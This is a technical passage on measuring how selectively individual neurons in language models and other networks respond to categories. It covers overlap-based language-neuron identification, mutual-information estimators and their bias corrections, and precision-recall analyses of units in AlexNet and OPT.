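A neuron can distinguish languages perfectly even if it is active equally often on all of them. If the gate's output is always near 3 on French and near 1 on six other languages, it is above zero on every token, so all seven activation rates are 1 and the entropy is at its maximum of 2.81 bits. If the output is instead clearly negative on English and positive on the other six languages, the English rate is 0, but the entropy falls only slightly, to 2.58 bits.

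In September 2026, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* proposed comparing the full distributions of the gate's output instead. For each neuron, the researchers made a histogram for each of the same seven languages from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They then measured the area that each pair of histograms shares:

overlap(k, k′) = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₖ′(v)) dv

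where pₖ(v) is now the density of the output v in language k. Identical distributions have an overlap of 1, and distributions with no values in common have an overlap of 0.

Next, the method splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. If that overlap is below a cutoff, the method selects the neuron and assigns it to the languages in the smaller group. A neuron assigned to one language is a single-language neuron, and a neuron assigned to two or three is a multi-language neuron. The cutoff in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.40. For two bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, an overlap of 0.40 corresponds to a d-prime of about 1.7.

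If the four invented units have a standard deviation of 1 in every category, the method classes U1 and U4 as single-language neurons for A, and U2 as a multi-language neuron for A and B. This arguably describes the three units better than any earlier measure. U3 also passes the cutoff, because its neighbouring categories overlap by only 0.32. But every possible division of its categories gives the same largest overlap, so its assignment would be arbitrary. Such neurons seem to be rare, since only 50 of the 3,626 neurons selected in Llama-3.1-8B had a third group distinct enough to pass the cutoff.

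Languages differ greatly in the proportion of their neurons they share with other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, 93.3% of the Chinese neurons are shared (376 multi-language and 27 single-language), compared with 8.4% of the Indonesian neurons (84 multi-language and 915 single-language). These figures depend on the set of seven languages, in which Japanese is the only other language written with Chinese characters. If the set included Malay, which is very similar to Indonesian, many of the Indonesian neurons might be shared too.

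The results also suggest a different explanation for the shortage of English neurons. In the three models examined most closely, 63% to 72% of the single-language neurons for English had a negative mean on English text. LAPE counts such neurons as inactive on most English tokens, so it can't assign them to English.

To test whether the selected neurons matter to their languages, the researchers replaced each neuron's output with its mean over the other languages and measured how much the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose in each language. Their selectivity score is

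selectivity = rise in loss on the target languages / rise in loss on the other languages

with both rises averaged within each group of languages and then added up over all the targets. Replacing single-language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss by 1.20 on the target language and 0.006 on the others, a score of about 200. When they moved randomly chosen neurons by the same number of standard deviations, the loss rose by only 0.013, on target and other languages alike.

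When each method could choose the same number of neurons, the new method's score in Llama was 4 to 8 times that of LAPE, but only 1.1 to 1.9 times that of Zhang and colleagues' revision. These comparisons warrant caution because the score's denominator, the rise on other languages, is so small. If that rise were 0.003 instead of 0.006, the score would double with no change in the effect on the target language.

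The advantage also depends on the replacement value. When the researchers replaced the neurons' outputs with their mean over other languages, the average rise on the target language was 1.20 for the new method's single-language neurons and 0.57 for LAPE's. When they set the outputs to zero, the averages were 0.37 and 0.41. LAPE's set was about 50% larger, so the new method still had more effect per neuron, but not overall. The researchers explain that many English neurons have outputs near zero on English text, so zeroing them changes little.

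The new method has a clearer advantage over LAPE when only the full activation, SiLU(g) × u, has been saved. The gate's output is positive on about 25% of tokens, and this rate varies by language. The full activation is positive on about 50% of tokens in every language, because u is positive about half the time. Every neuron then has nearly the same entropy, so LAPE can barely distinguish between them. Using the full activation to select neurons cut LAPE's selectivity in Llama by about 80% and the new method's by about 29%. The study covers only gated models, so it isn't clear how much the method would add in a model with ReLU, where all negative inputs produce the same output.

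### Recurring neurons and scale

Sparsity measures can also summarize how a population of neurons changes as models grow. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied what they call Rosetta neurons, which recur across independently trained models. They ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Two neurons, one from each model, match if each is the other's most highly correlated counterpart.

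The number of matches grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so their share of all neurons falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The importance of the r-th feature is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1, and sʳ measures how well a single neuron isolates that feature from others. The network maximizes

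Σ r^(−β) log(1 + sʳ) subject to Σ sʳ ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature further brings diminishing returns. In the solution, the number of well-isolated features grows as N^(1/β), so the observed exponents would correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The model also predicts that the features already isolated become cleaner as N grows, while the average isolation of the rest falls towards zero.

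Dravid and colleagues tested this prediction in language models using a neuron's output weights. The final layer of a transformer has a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model is more likely to predict a token when the residual stream points in the direction of its vector. Dravid and colleagues computed the cosine between the neuron's output vector and each token's vector, then took the excess kurtosis of these cosines. If the cosines for 50,000 tokens were normally distributed except for ten tokens 20 standard deviations above the mean, those ten would raise the excess kurtosis from 0 to about 27.

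In Pythia, the average kurtosis of recurring neurons rose with model size, while that of the other neurons fell and stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same separation. The kurtosis comes from the output weights, whereas the matching used activations, so the result isn't simply a consequence of how the neurons were chosen. But average kurtosis can be misleading, because a few neurons with extreme values can raise it greatly. Dravid and colleagues themselves treat the measure as a proxy for comparing populations.

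This kurtosis describes which tokens a neuron promotes or suppresses when it is active, not what makes it active. It is calculated without stimuli or activations, so it is not a property of a tuning curve. Swapping the input weights of two neurons would swap their tuning curves but leave the kurtosis of each unchanged. A neuron's tuning curve could peak at "New" while its output weights promote "York". A neuron could also have a high kurtosis despite being unselective, if it promoted a handful of tokens in response to many unrelated inputs.

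Dravid and colleagues also took the 20 contexts that most activated each recurring neuron in Pythia and sorted them by document type. As model size increased, code and mathematics made up a growing share of these contexts relative to their frequency in the data. Random samples of other neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models had the same training data, so the shift was not due to larger models seeing more code.

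In a further test, the researchers used one recurring neuron in Pythia-6.9B to find JavaScript in a collection of functions in six programming languages. They ranked the functions by the neuron's mean activation and kept the top-ranked ones, up to the number of tokens in the JavaScript portion. About 98% of the selection was JavaScript, compared with 9% for a non-recurring neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript and 6% for a random selection. They had chosen both neurons beforehand using different data. But the test compared only one neuron of each kind, and the recurring neuron was the most strongly activated of the JavaScript candidates, so its accuracy is weak evidence about a typical recurring neuron.

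## Mutual information between activation and label

U3 is the only one of the four invented units with a different mean for every category, yet none of the indices so far puts it alone in first place. Mutual information does, provided the responses don't vary too much. It measures how many bits a unit's activation gives, on average, about the category of the text. With S for the category and R for the response,

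I(R; S) = H(S) − H(S | R)

where H(S), the entropy of the category frequencies p(s) in bits, measures how uncertain an observer is before seeing the activation. H(S | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. An equivalent formula is

I(R; S) = Σₛ p(s) Σᵣ p(r | s) log₂ [p(r | s) / p(r)]

which compares how often each activation occurs within a category with how often it occurs overall. The result is zero only if the two are independent.

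With five equally common categories, H(S) is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Suppose U1 always responds with exactly its mean. An activation of 8 identifies the category as A. An activation of 1, which occurs on four-fifths of texts, leaves four equally likely categories, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 bits, so U1 gives 2.32 − 1.6 = 0.72 bits of information about the category. The table also shows the information when the responses are normally distributed around each mean.

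| Unit | Means | No spread | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| U2 | 8, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| U3 | 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 2.32 | 1.49 | 0.20 |
| U4 | 18, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.19 |

When activations don't vary within a category, U3's activation identifies every category and provides all 2.32 bits, although U3 is the least selective of the first three units by the contrast index. U4 provides as much information as U1 because its constant baseline adds none. U3 ranks first because its activation differs by small steps of 2 between neighbouring categories. At a within-category standard deviation of 5, the spread obscures these steps and U2 ranks first.

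Dividing the mutual information by H(S) gives a score from 0 to 1, which makes rare and common labels easier to compare. Without spread, the score is 0.31 for U1 and U4, 0.42 for U2 and 1 for U3. Some neurons in OPT detect a single word almost perfectly. If a word makes up one token in 10,000, even a perfect detector gives only 0.0015 bits about whether the current token is that word. This equals H(S), so the normalized score is 1.

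### Why high information is not narrow tuning

Mutual information depends only on whether activations differ between categories, not on which activation goes with which category. A unit with mean activations of 1, 8, 8, 8 and 8 gives 0.72 bits, the same as U1, because a weak response to A identifies A just as well as a strong one would. The first unit's contrast index is only 0.12. Reversing the sign of a gated neuron's activations also leaves the information unchanged, so negative activations need no adjustment.

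A unit's activation can carry information about the label even when its tuning curve is flat. Suppose a unit responds with 8 to every English sentence, and with 80 to a tenth of French sentences and 0 to the rest. Both means are 8, so every selectivity index based on means is zero. But the activation always identifies the language, so the mutual information is 1 bit if the two languages are equally common. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, lists it as an advantage of mutual information that it detects relationships involving the variance or higher moments as well as the mean.

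Like variance explained, a score of 0.72 bits doesn't show which category the unit prefers, or whether it prefers one. The experimenter needs the tuning curve for that. Information and selectivity can also change in opposite directions, as Morcos and colleagues found when they added batch normalization to image classifiers.

One also can't add up the information from several units. Two copies of the same unit give no more information than one. If five units each perfectly detect a different one of five equally likely categories, each gives 0.72 bits, for a sum of 3.61, but together they can't give more than the 2.32 bits in the label.

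### Position-tuned neurons in OPT

In 2023, Voita and colleagues used mutual information to find neurons in the OPT models that respond to a token's position in the text. They had noticed some neurons that never activated except at the first few positions, whatever the text, and wanted a systematic way to find others. Because every text had the full 2,048 tokens, all T positions were equally common, and for an on-off response the general formula reduces to

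I = (1/T) Σ [fₚ log(fₚ / f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ) / (1 − f))]

where fₚ is the neuron's frequency of activation at position p and f is its frequency over all positions. Each term measures how far the frequency at one position departs from the overall frequency. The term is zero where the two are equal.

Voita and colleagues kept neurons whose mutual information was above 0.05, but did not state the base of the logarithm. If the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits, and the mutual information for a neuron that is only on or off is at most 0.69 nats.

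A neuron that is always active in a quarter of the positions and silent elsewhere has f = 0.25. Each term is ln(1/0.25) = 1.386 in the active quarter and ln(1/0.75) = 0.288 in the rest. The average over all positions is 0.56 nats, far above the threshold.

A neuron might instead be active on 60% of tokens in the first half of the text and 40% in the second. Every term is then 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or 0.02 nats, and the method misses the neuron, even though its weak dependence on position could be real. The rates would have to be about 66% and 34% for the neuron to pass.

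A fixed threshold also disadvantages neurons that are rarely active. If a neuron is active only at the first ten positions, position fully determines its activity, but its mutual information is only 0.03 nats, so it fails. With natural logarithms, such a neuron passes only if it covers at least 18 positions. The method could therefore miss some of the neurons that motivated it. Dividing by the entropy of the neuron's on-off response would fix this, because any neuron whose activity is fully determined by position would then score 1.

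Voita and colleagues sorted the neurons they found by the shape of their frequency curves.

| Type | Frequency of activation against position |
|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Rises and falls repeatedly along the text |
| Both extremes | Near 0 in some ranges and near 1 in others without oscillating, most often switching on or off at one position |
| One extreme | Reaches 0 or 1 in some ranges, but not both |
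| Other | Depends strongly on position without staying at 0 or 1 |

In the clearest oscillatory neurons, activation frequency switches between exactly 0 and 1, so position alone determines whether the neuron is active. Ten such neurons in the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model together cover every position, and all ten are needed to do so. Their active ranges have almost the same pattern, shifted by a different amount for each neuron.

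Oscillatory neurons were the most common type in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, while the larger models had none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, neurons with only one extreme also replaced neurons with both. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on absolute position and more on something meaningful.

Part of the difference between sizes could also come from how many updates each model received. In 125-million-parameter models trained for the study, oscillatory neurons appeared after 300,000 batches but not after 50,000 or 150,000. A model trained for the study without position encoding also had neurons strongly tuned to position, but no oscillatory ones. OPT adds a learned vector for each position to the input, while many newer models encode position inside attention, so the types of position-tuned neurons may differ in those models.

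### Estimating information from samples

Mutual information for an on-off response can be estimated from a table of counts. A continuous activation is harder because almost every value occurs only once, so the probabilities p(r | s) can't be estimated by counting individual values.

The simplest way to estimate the mutual information is to divide the activations into bins and count how many texts of each category fall into each bin. Ross used bins with equal numbers of data points and found that small bins overestimate the information and large ones underestimate it. With one text per bin, every activation seems to identify its category, so the estimate equals the label's entropy even for an unrelated unit. With all texts in one bin, the estimate is zero. Some size in between gives the right answer, but it is hard to find. In two simulated data sets with 10,000 points each and the same label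 frequencies, the best sizes were about 100 and 600 points per bin.

Ross's alternative uses distances between neighbouring activations. For each text, one finds the k-th closest activation among texts of the same category, then counts how many texts of any category lie within that distance. Call this number m. The estimate in nats is

I = ψ(N) + ψ(k) − ⟨ψ(Nₛ)⟩ − ⟨ψ(m)⟩

where N is the number of texts, Nₛ is the number in the same category as the text, ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and the angle brackets are averages over texts. Suppose there are many texts in five equal categories and k is 3. If the third-closest French text is also only the sixth-closest text overall, French texts make up half of the neighbourhood instead of the fifth one would expect by chance. This text contributes about 0.83 nats, or 1.2 bits. A k of 3 worked well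 in all of Ross's tests, and no bin size did better than this method on both simulated distributions.

The method runs into trouble with ReLU neurons and sparse-autoencoder latents, because many of their activations are exactly zero. The distance to the nearest neighbours is then zero too. *A New Mutual Information Estimator for Continuous Censored Variables* describes a version that lets k change at such points. Another solution is to split the information into two parts. If Z is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't, then

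I(R; S) = I(Z; S) + p(Z = 1) × I(R; S | Z = 1)

The mutual information can be split into a part from when the unit is active and a part from how strongly it is active. The first part needs only counts, and the second uses only the active texts, where ties are rare. The split also shows which part the information comes from.

A third approach is the Gaussian copula, which Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016), in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*, introduced for brain recordings. For two continuous variables, such as a number neuron's activation and n, one replaces each value with its rank and converts the ranks to the corresponding values of a normal distribution. If r is the correlation between the converted variables, the estimate is

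I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.23 gives 0.04 bits. This calculation takes little computation and doesn't require choosing bins. For a label such as language, one compares the entropy of all the converted activations with the average of the entropies within the categories, treating the activations as normally distributed in both cases.

*Tracing the Flow of Perceptual Features in an Algorithmic Brain Network* explains that the method makes no assumption about how each variable is distributed but assumes a particular form for the relationship between them. Like linear correlation, the method gives a score of zero to a bell-shaped curve centred on the middle of the range.

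*INTENSE* (Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues, 2026) measures the selectivity of neurons in mice. It gives its mutual information estimator both x and (x − c)², where c is usually the median of x, so that a single peak shows up as a relationship with the squared term. For directions, it uses sines and cosines. In the mouse hippocampus, plain correlation found only 54% of the relationships detected this way, and 30% of those with head or body direction.

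Others have used the Gaussian copula on artificial networks much smaller than language models. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, measured the information that single units in 250-unit recurrent networks carried about the stimulus in a decision task. One group of units carried information about evidence for one choice, and another group about evidence for the opposite choice.

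### The upward bias and how to correct it

Estimates from limited data are too high on average. If a unit has nothing to do with language, its activations on 50 French texts will still differ a little from those on 50 German ones, and the formula treats the difference as information. With B bins, C labels and N independent samples, the average estimate for an unrelated unit is approximately

(B − 1)(C − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

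This follows from a standard result that Pospelov and colleagues also use. For independent variables and large samples, 2N ln 2 times the estimate in bits has a chi-squared distribution with (B − 1)(C − 1) degrees of freedom. The mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom.

With 10 bins, 20 labels and 1,000 samples, the bias is 171/1,386, or about 0.12 bits. Estimates for units unrelated to the label would scatter around this value with a standard deviation of about 0.013 bits. An estimate of 0.12 bits is therefore no evidence of selectivity, and an estimate of 0.20 bits probably reflects about 0.08 bits of mutual information.

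Token position takes many values, so the bias in estimated mutual information can be large even for an on-off response. With ten texts of 2,048 tokens, the estimate for a neuron unrelated to position would average about 0.05 nats, which is Voita and colleagues' threshold. With a million tokens, it would average 0.001 nats.

Subtracting the bias with the formula assumes that the samples are independent, but neighbouring tokens in a text are not. If a unit responds to football, a few French sports reports could supply thousands of high activations, all caused by one topic. When language is the label, N is closer to the number of texts than to the number of tokens.

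Shuffling the labels gives an estimate of the bias without the formula. The experimenter assigns the labels to the texts at random, recomputes the information, and repeats this many times. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, a study of brain rhythms, used the average of 100 shuffles as the estimate of the bias and computed it separately for each cell. Separate estimates matter because the bias can differ between units. In simulations of cells that respond to an animal's location, *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* found that the bias in a related measure was larger for cells that fired less. A similar difference in bias could distort a comparison of sparse latents with more active neurons.

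The shuffle has to preserve the dependence between samples. For a language label, labels are moved between whole texts. For recordings over time, Pospelov and colleagues shift the whole sequence of behaviour relative to the neural activity, so each sequence keeps its internal structure. In their simulated data, 5% of the pairs of neurons and variables were truly related. Tests that treated every moment as independent did barely better than guessing, with only 6–13% of their detections correct.

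Subtracting the shuffled average can overcorrect for highly informative units. If U3's activation did not vary within a category, every text in that category would fall into the same bin and the estimate would be exactly right. With 100 texts per category and 5 bins, the shuffled average would still be 0.02 bits, so subtracting it would make the estimate too low.

A further option is to see how the estimate changes with the amount of data. If the bias is proportional to 1/N, using half the data doubles it, so

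corrected I = 2 × I(all data) − I(half the data)

If the estimate is 0.50 bits with all the data and 0.62 bits with half of it, the corrected value is 0.38 bits. The jackknife is similar but leaves out one sample at a time. *Invariant neural responses for sensory categories revealed by the time-varying information* uses the jackknife to correct the firing rates from which it computes information, because each sound was presented only a few times.

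### Separating language from script

When languages differ in script, conditional mutual information measures how much the activation reveals about language once the script is known:

I(R; L | W) = Σ p(w) × I(R; L | W = w)

where L is the language and W the writing system. In practice, one computes the information separately for texts in each script and averages the results.

Suppose an experimenter has equal numbers of Russian and Serbian texts. Of the Russian texts, 90% are in Cyrillic and 10% in Latin letters, and the proportions are reversed for Serbian. One unit is active on all Cyrillic text and another on all Russian text.

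| Unit is active on | About language | About language, given script | About script | About script, given language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic | 0.53 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Russian | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |

The Cyrillic unit gives 0.53 bits of information about language, which could easily be mistaken for language selectivity, but it gives none once the script is known. The Russian unit has the opposite pattern.

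The difference between conditional and ordinary mutual information is called interaction information. A negative value means that the information about language and the information about script overlap. Here it is −0.53 for both units, so it doesn't show which variable each unit follows. Pospelov and colleagues therefore look at what fraction of its information each variable keeps when the other is known. For the Cyrillic unit, this fraction is 0 for language and 0.47 for script.

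Interaction information can also be positive. If all four combinations of language and script are equally common, a unit that is active only on Russian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin letters gives no information about either label alone. But if the script is known, the unit's activation identifies the language, which gives 1 bit.

Conditional information can't separate labels that always vary together. If all the Russian texts are in Cyrillic and all the Serbian ones in Latin letters, each script has only one language and the conditional information is zero for every unit, even one that responds to Russian rather than to Cyrillic. Splitting the data by script also increases the bias. With 10 bins, 20 languages and 1,000 texts, conditioning on two scripts doubles the bias to 0.25 bits if every language occurs in both.

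Researchers can break the correlation between language and script by transliterating text. In April 2026, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* reported such a test on Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers converted sentences in non-Latin scripts to Latin letters, used LAPE to find the neurons and latents associated with each version, and compared the two sets. The overlap, measured as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either, was typically below 0.3. Even adding or removing accents in the romanized text changed most of the units. Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect, with an overlap often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts.

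This is good evidence that many of these units don't respond to language alone. But they don't seem to respond to script alone either. A unit for Latin letters should be active on both English and romanized Hindi, yet the sets of units for English and romanized text barely overlapped. The units may respond to particular tokens or spelling patterns, which depend on both language and script. Automatic transliteration also produces unusual text, which could activate different units because it is unfamiliar. The study compared sets of units and did not compute conditional information, so it is unclear how much information a typical unit would still carry about language when the script is known.

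Mutual information also depends on the choice of languages. Suppose one of the neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* is always active on these two languages and never on the other five in the test. Its activation would give 0.86 bits of information about the language, more than the 0.59 bits from a perfect detector of Chinese. But it would add no information about the language if we already knew whether the text contains Chinese characters.

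In the mouse recordings, Pospelov and colleagues controlled for correlated variables, which reduced the number of cases in which a neuron seemed to respond to several things from 1,480 to 868. Most of the reduction came from rules set in advance, such as counting a neuron as selective only for running when it appeared selective for both running and speed. They used conditional information for the 260 pairs of related variables that these rules didn't settle, and in 92.7% of those pairs the neuron still counted as selective for both variables. Conditional information can control only for variables that someone has measured, so for text the experimenter has to label any property that might explain the apparent selectivity, such as topic or script.

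### Saliency and selectivity from tail probabilities

Mutual information can also form the basis of a selectivity index for single concepts. In January 2026, Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, proposed one that uses a neuron's rank. For each concept, they compute the information that every neuron's activation gives about whether the concept is present. The tail probability p is the share of neurons that give at least as much information as the neuron in question. They then define

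surprisal = −ln p

selectivity = surprisal for this concept / sum of surprisals for all concepts

Surprisal is their measure of saliency, meaning how much the neuron stands out from others for that concept. Selectivity is the share of a neuron's total surprisal that comes from one concept, so a neuron that stands out for many concepts has low selectivity for each.

They applied these measures to TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data and is not a language model. The tables described emergency patients, and the concepts were their diagnosis codes. TabPFN has 12 layers with 192 recorded values each, for a total of 2,304 neurons, so the highest possible surprisal is ln 2,304 ≈ 7.74.

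Most neurons scored low on both measures. For each of four prediction tasks, Knauer and Rodner picked the neuron and concept with the best combination of the two. For predicting transfer to intensive care, they picked a neuron in the last layer with a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations and a surprisal of 6.13, meaning that it ranked fifth among the 2,304 neurons. This result and one from another task, with a selectivity of 0.62, were statistically significant, but the other two were not. No neuron had a selectivity above 0.73, so they found none that responded almost exclusively to one concept.

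Surprisal uses only ranks, so a high value doesn't mean that the neuron gives much information. Even if a concept's labels were random, some neuron would rank first and receive a surprisal of 7.74. In the task of predicting critical outcomes, the chosen neuron ranked first for its concept, but its selectivity was only 0.30 and its corrected p-value was 1.

Selectivity also falls as the list of concepts grows, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge. An average neuron has a surprisal of about 1 for each concept. A neuron with a surprisal of 7.74 for one concept and 1 for each of the others therefore has a selectivity of 0.66 with five concepts and 0.29 with twenty. Their significance test adjusts for the number of concepts but assumes that the scores for different concepts are independent, which is doubtful for diagnostic codes arranged in a hierarchy and would be equally doubtful for related languages.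 The definitions are not specific to tables, so one could compute the same scores for the neurons of a language model, though it would be sensible to report the information in bits as well.

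## Precision, recall and the strongest activations

A unit can give a lot of information about a category and still be a poor detector of it. To test a unit as a detector, an experimenter chooses a threshold, counts the unit as firing on every token where its activation exceeds it, and compares the firings with the tokens' category labels.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Recall (also hit rate or sensitivity) | Share of the category on which the unit fires |
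| False-alarm rate | Share of everything else on which the unit fires |
| Specificity | 1 − false-alarm rate |
| Informedness | Recall + specificity − 1, which equals recall − false-alarm rate |
| Precision | Share of the unit's firings that fall in the category |

Only precision depends on how common the category is. If the category makes up a share π of all tokens, h is the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

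precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

### Rare categories

A unit can score high on both the contrast index and informedness even when most of its firings fall outside the category. Suppose a category covers 1 token in 1,000, and a unit fires on 90% of those tokens and 1% of all others. If firing counts as 1 and silence as 0, the two means are 0.9 and 0.01, so the contrast index is 0.98 and informedness is 0.89. In a million tokens, the unit fires on 900 of the 1,000 tokens in the category and 9,990 of the 999,000 outside it, so only about 8% of its firings fall in the category.

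If the category covered a fifth of the tokens, as in a balanced test of five languages, the same unit would have 96% precision. A balanced test therefore can't show how the unit behaves on ordinary text. The unit would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 to reach 90% precision on the rare category with the same recall.

Raising the threshold usually increases precision and always lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. The next table shows the trade-off for the same unit, assuming its activations are normally distributed with the same spread inside and outside the category. The threshold is measured in standard deviations above the mean activation for tokens outside the category.

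| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 96% | 3.6% | 2.6% | 0.93 |
| 2.3 | 90% | 1% | 8% | 0.89 |
| 3.6 | 50% | 0.016% | 76% | 0.50 |
| 4.5 | 19% | 0.0003% | 98% | 0.19 |

Informedness peaks at a threshold of 1.8, where almost all firings are outside the category. Informedness gives one per cent of the category the same weight as one per cent of the rest, although the rest is 999 times as large. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only if precision and recall are both high. It is 0.15 at a threshold of 2.3 and about 0.6 at 3.6.

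Two other measures cover all thresholds at once. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random token from the category has a higher activation than a random token from outside it. An unrelated unit scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. To compute average precision, one ranks all tokens by activation from highest to lowest, finds the precision of the list down to each token from the category, and averages these values. If a category has three tokens and they rank first, second and fifth, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/5) / 3, or 0.87. An unrelated unit has an average precision of about π, the category's share of all tokens.

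The unit in the table has an AUC of 0.995 whether the category is rare or common. Its average precision is 0.98 if the category covers a fifth of the tokens, but only about 0.64 if it covers 1 in 1,000. For this reason, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the area under the precision–recall curve, which is essentially average precision. The paper tests how well autoencoder latents pick out one image category from all the others, and one of its data sets has 1,000 categories.

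A high AUC on a small test is also weak evidence about false alarms. *Agaram 2.5B* reports an AUC of 0.998 for a direction in the residual stream that separates prompts that need a tool from prompts that don't. The test had 12 prompts that needed a tool and 48 that didn't, which makes 576 pairs, and a single pair in the wrong order gives an AUC of 0.998. On 48 negative examples, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce no false alarms 62% of the time.

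### Monarch butterflies in AlexNet

Researchers had disagreed about whether image networks contain "object detectors", partly because they used different measures, so Gale and colleagues applied many measures to the same units. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded 233 units from its last convolutional layer, 2,738 from the first fully connected layer and 2,239 from the second.

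One measure came from Zhou and colleagues, who in 2015 looked at the 60 images that activated each unit most and called the unit an object detector if more than 75% of them showed the same object. This is precision at a very high activation threshold. The other measures included the contrast index, maximum informedness, and recall at the lowest threshold that gives 100% or 95% precision.

The measures often gave different results. Across units, the contrast index had a correlation of 0.38 with precision (the share of the 100 most activating images that belong to one category) and only 0.09 with recall at 95% precision. The table shows the two units with the highest contrast index and the two with the highest precision in the fully connected layers.

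| Unit | Contrast index | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| fc7.31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc6.582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| fc6.1199 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7.255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A unit that is inactive on most images can have a high contrast index even if several categories activate it about equally. In layer fc7, the average contrast index was 0.85 for a unit's preferred category and 0.83 for its second-best. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, although orangutans were the most common category among its strongest activations.

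High precision could be just as misleading. Unit fc6.1199 is the monarch butterfly unit whose responses ranged from 0 to 95. Of its 60 strongest activations, 59 were on monarchs, so by Zhou and colleagues' criterion it is a monarch detector. But the data contained 1,241 monarchs, so its recall at that threshold was 5%. The highest recall any unit reached at perfect precision was 8%, by fc7.255, which responded more strongly to at least one image of something else than to 92% of the monarchs.

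At the threshold that maximizes informedness, recall was much higher, but there were also many more false alarms. The best unit had an informedness of 0.91 for monarchs, and Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above its threshold showed something else. They call this the false-alarm rate, but under their own definition that rate can be at most 9% when informedness is 0.91. The figure is actually 1 − precision, the share of firings outside the category. Their counts put that share at no more than about 98%, because monarchs made up only 0.17% of the images and a false-alarm rate of 9% would give about 50 false alarms for every hit.

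The low precision at this threshold therefore comes mostly from the base rate, and a unit with low precision here could still separate monarchs from other images quite well. The low recall at high precision is better evidence against calling these units detectors. Perfect precision is a strict standard, since one mislabelled photograph among 720,000 can ruin the score, but Gale and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of the firings to be wrong.

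They also asked people to interpret the units. For each unit, an image generator produced 100 pictures that activated it strongly, and five or six volunteers said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the output units but for only 3–4% of the hidden units tested. When volunteers agreed on an object in a hidden unit's pictures, that object matched the category of the most activating photograph only 23–34% of the time. For example, volunteers saw dogs in the pictures for one unit whose highest mean activation was for computer monitors.

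Gale and colleagues also examined units that an automatic labelling method had identified as bus detectors in two newer networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. For each unit, at least 40 of the 100 images that activated it most were not of buses. But only 0.3% of the test images were of buses, so the best unit's precision was still almost 200 times the base rate.

Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, and that units like fc6.1199 respond to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs. They acknowledge that this conclusion depends on what "detector" means. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, so recall and precision both exceed 50%. This is a useful minimum for language models too, as long as the experimenter measures precision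 on text where the category is as rare as in normal use.

### Localist units in recurrent networks

A unit is localist for a category if every member of the category activates it more than every non-member does. Some activation threshold then gives perfect precision and recall. Neuroscientists call a neuron that responds this way to one person or object a "grandmother cell". None of the AlexNet units tested were localist, but Bowers and colleagues had reported many localist units in 2014 and 2016, in recurrent networks they built to model human short-term memory. Some of these units responded only to words containing a particular letter, such as "j".

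The localist units appeared when a network learned to recall a series of words, but not when it learned words one at a time. Bowers and colleagues attribute this to the "superposition catastrophe". If each word is a pattern spread over many units, the patterns for several words held in memory together can blend into an ambiguous one. Using separate units for each word avoids this. AlexNet classifies one image at a time, so it doesn't face this problem. However, Gale and colleagues point out that the recurrent networks were also very small, so the difference could be due to size instead.

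### Token detectors in OPT

Some neurons in large language models come close to being localist. To identify token detectors in the OPT models, Voita and colleagues started with neurons for which one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of activations. They counted a token as covered if the neuron was active on at least 95% of the token's occurrences (a recall requirement). They then accepted the neuron if the covered tokens together accounted for at least 95% of its activations (a precision requirement).

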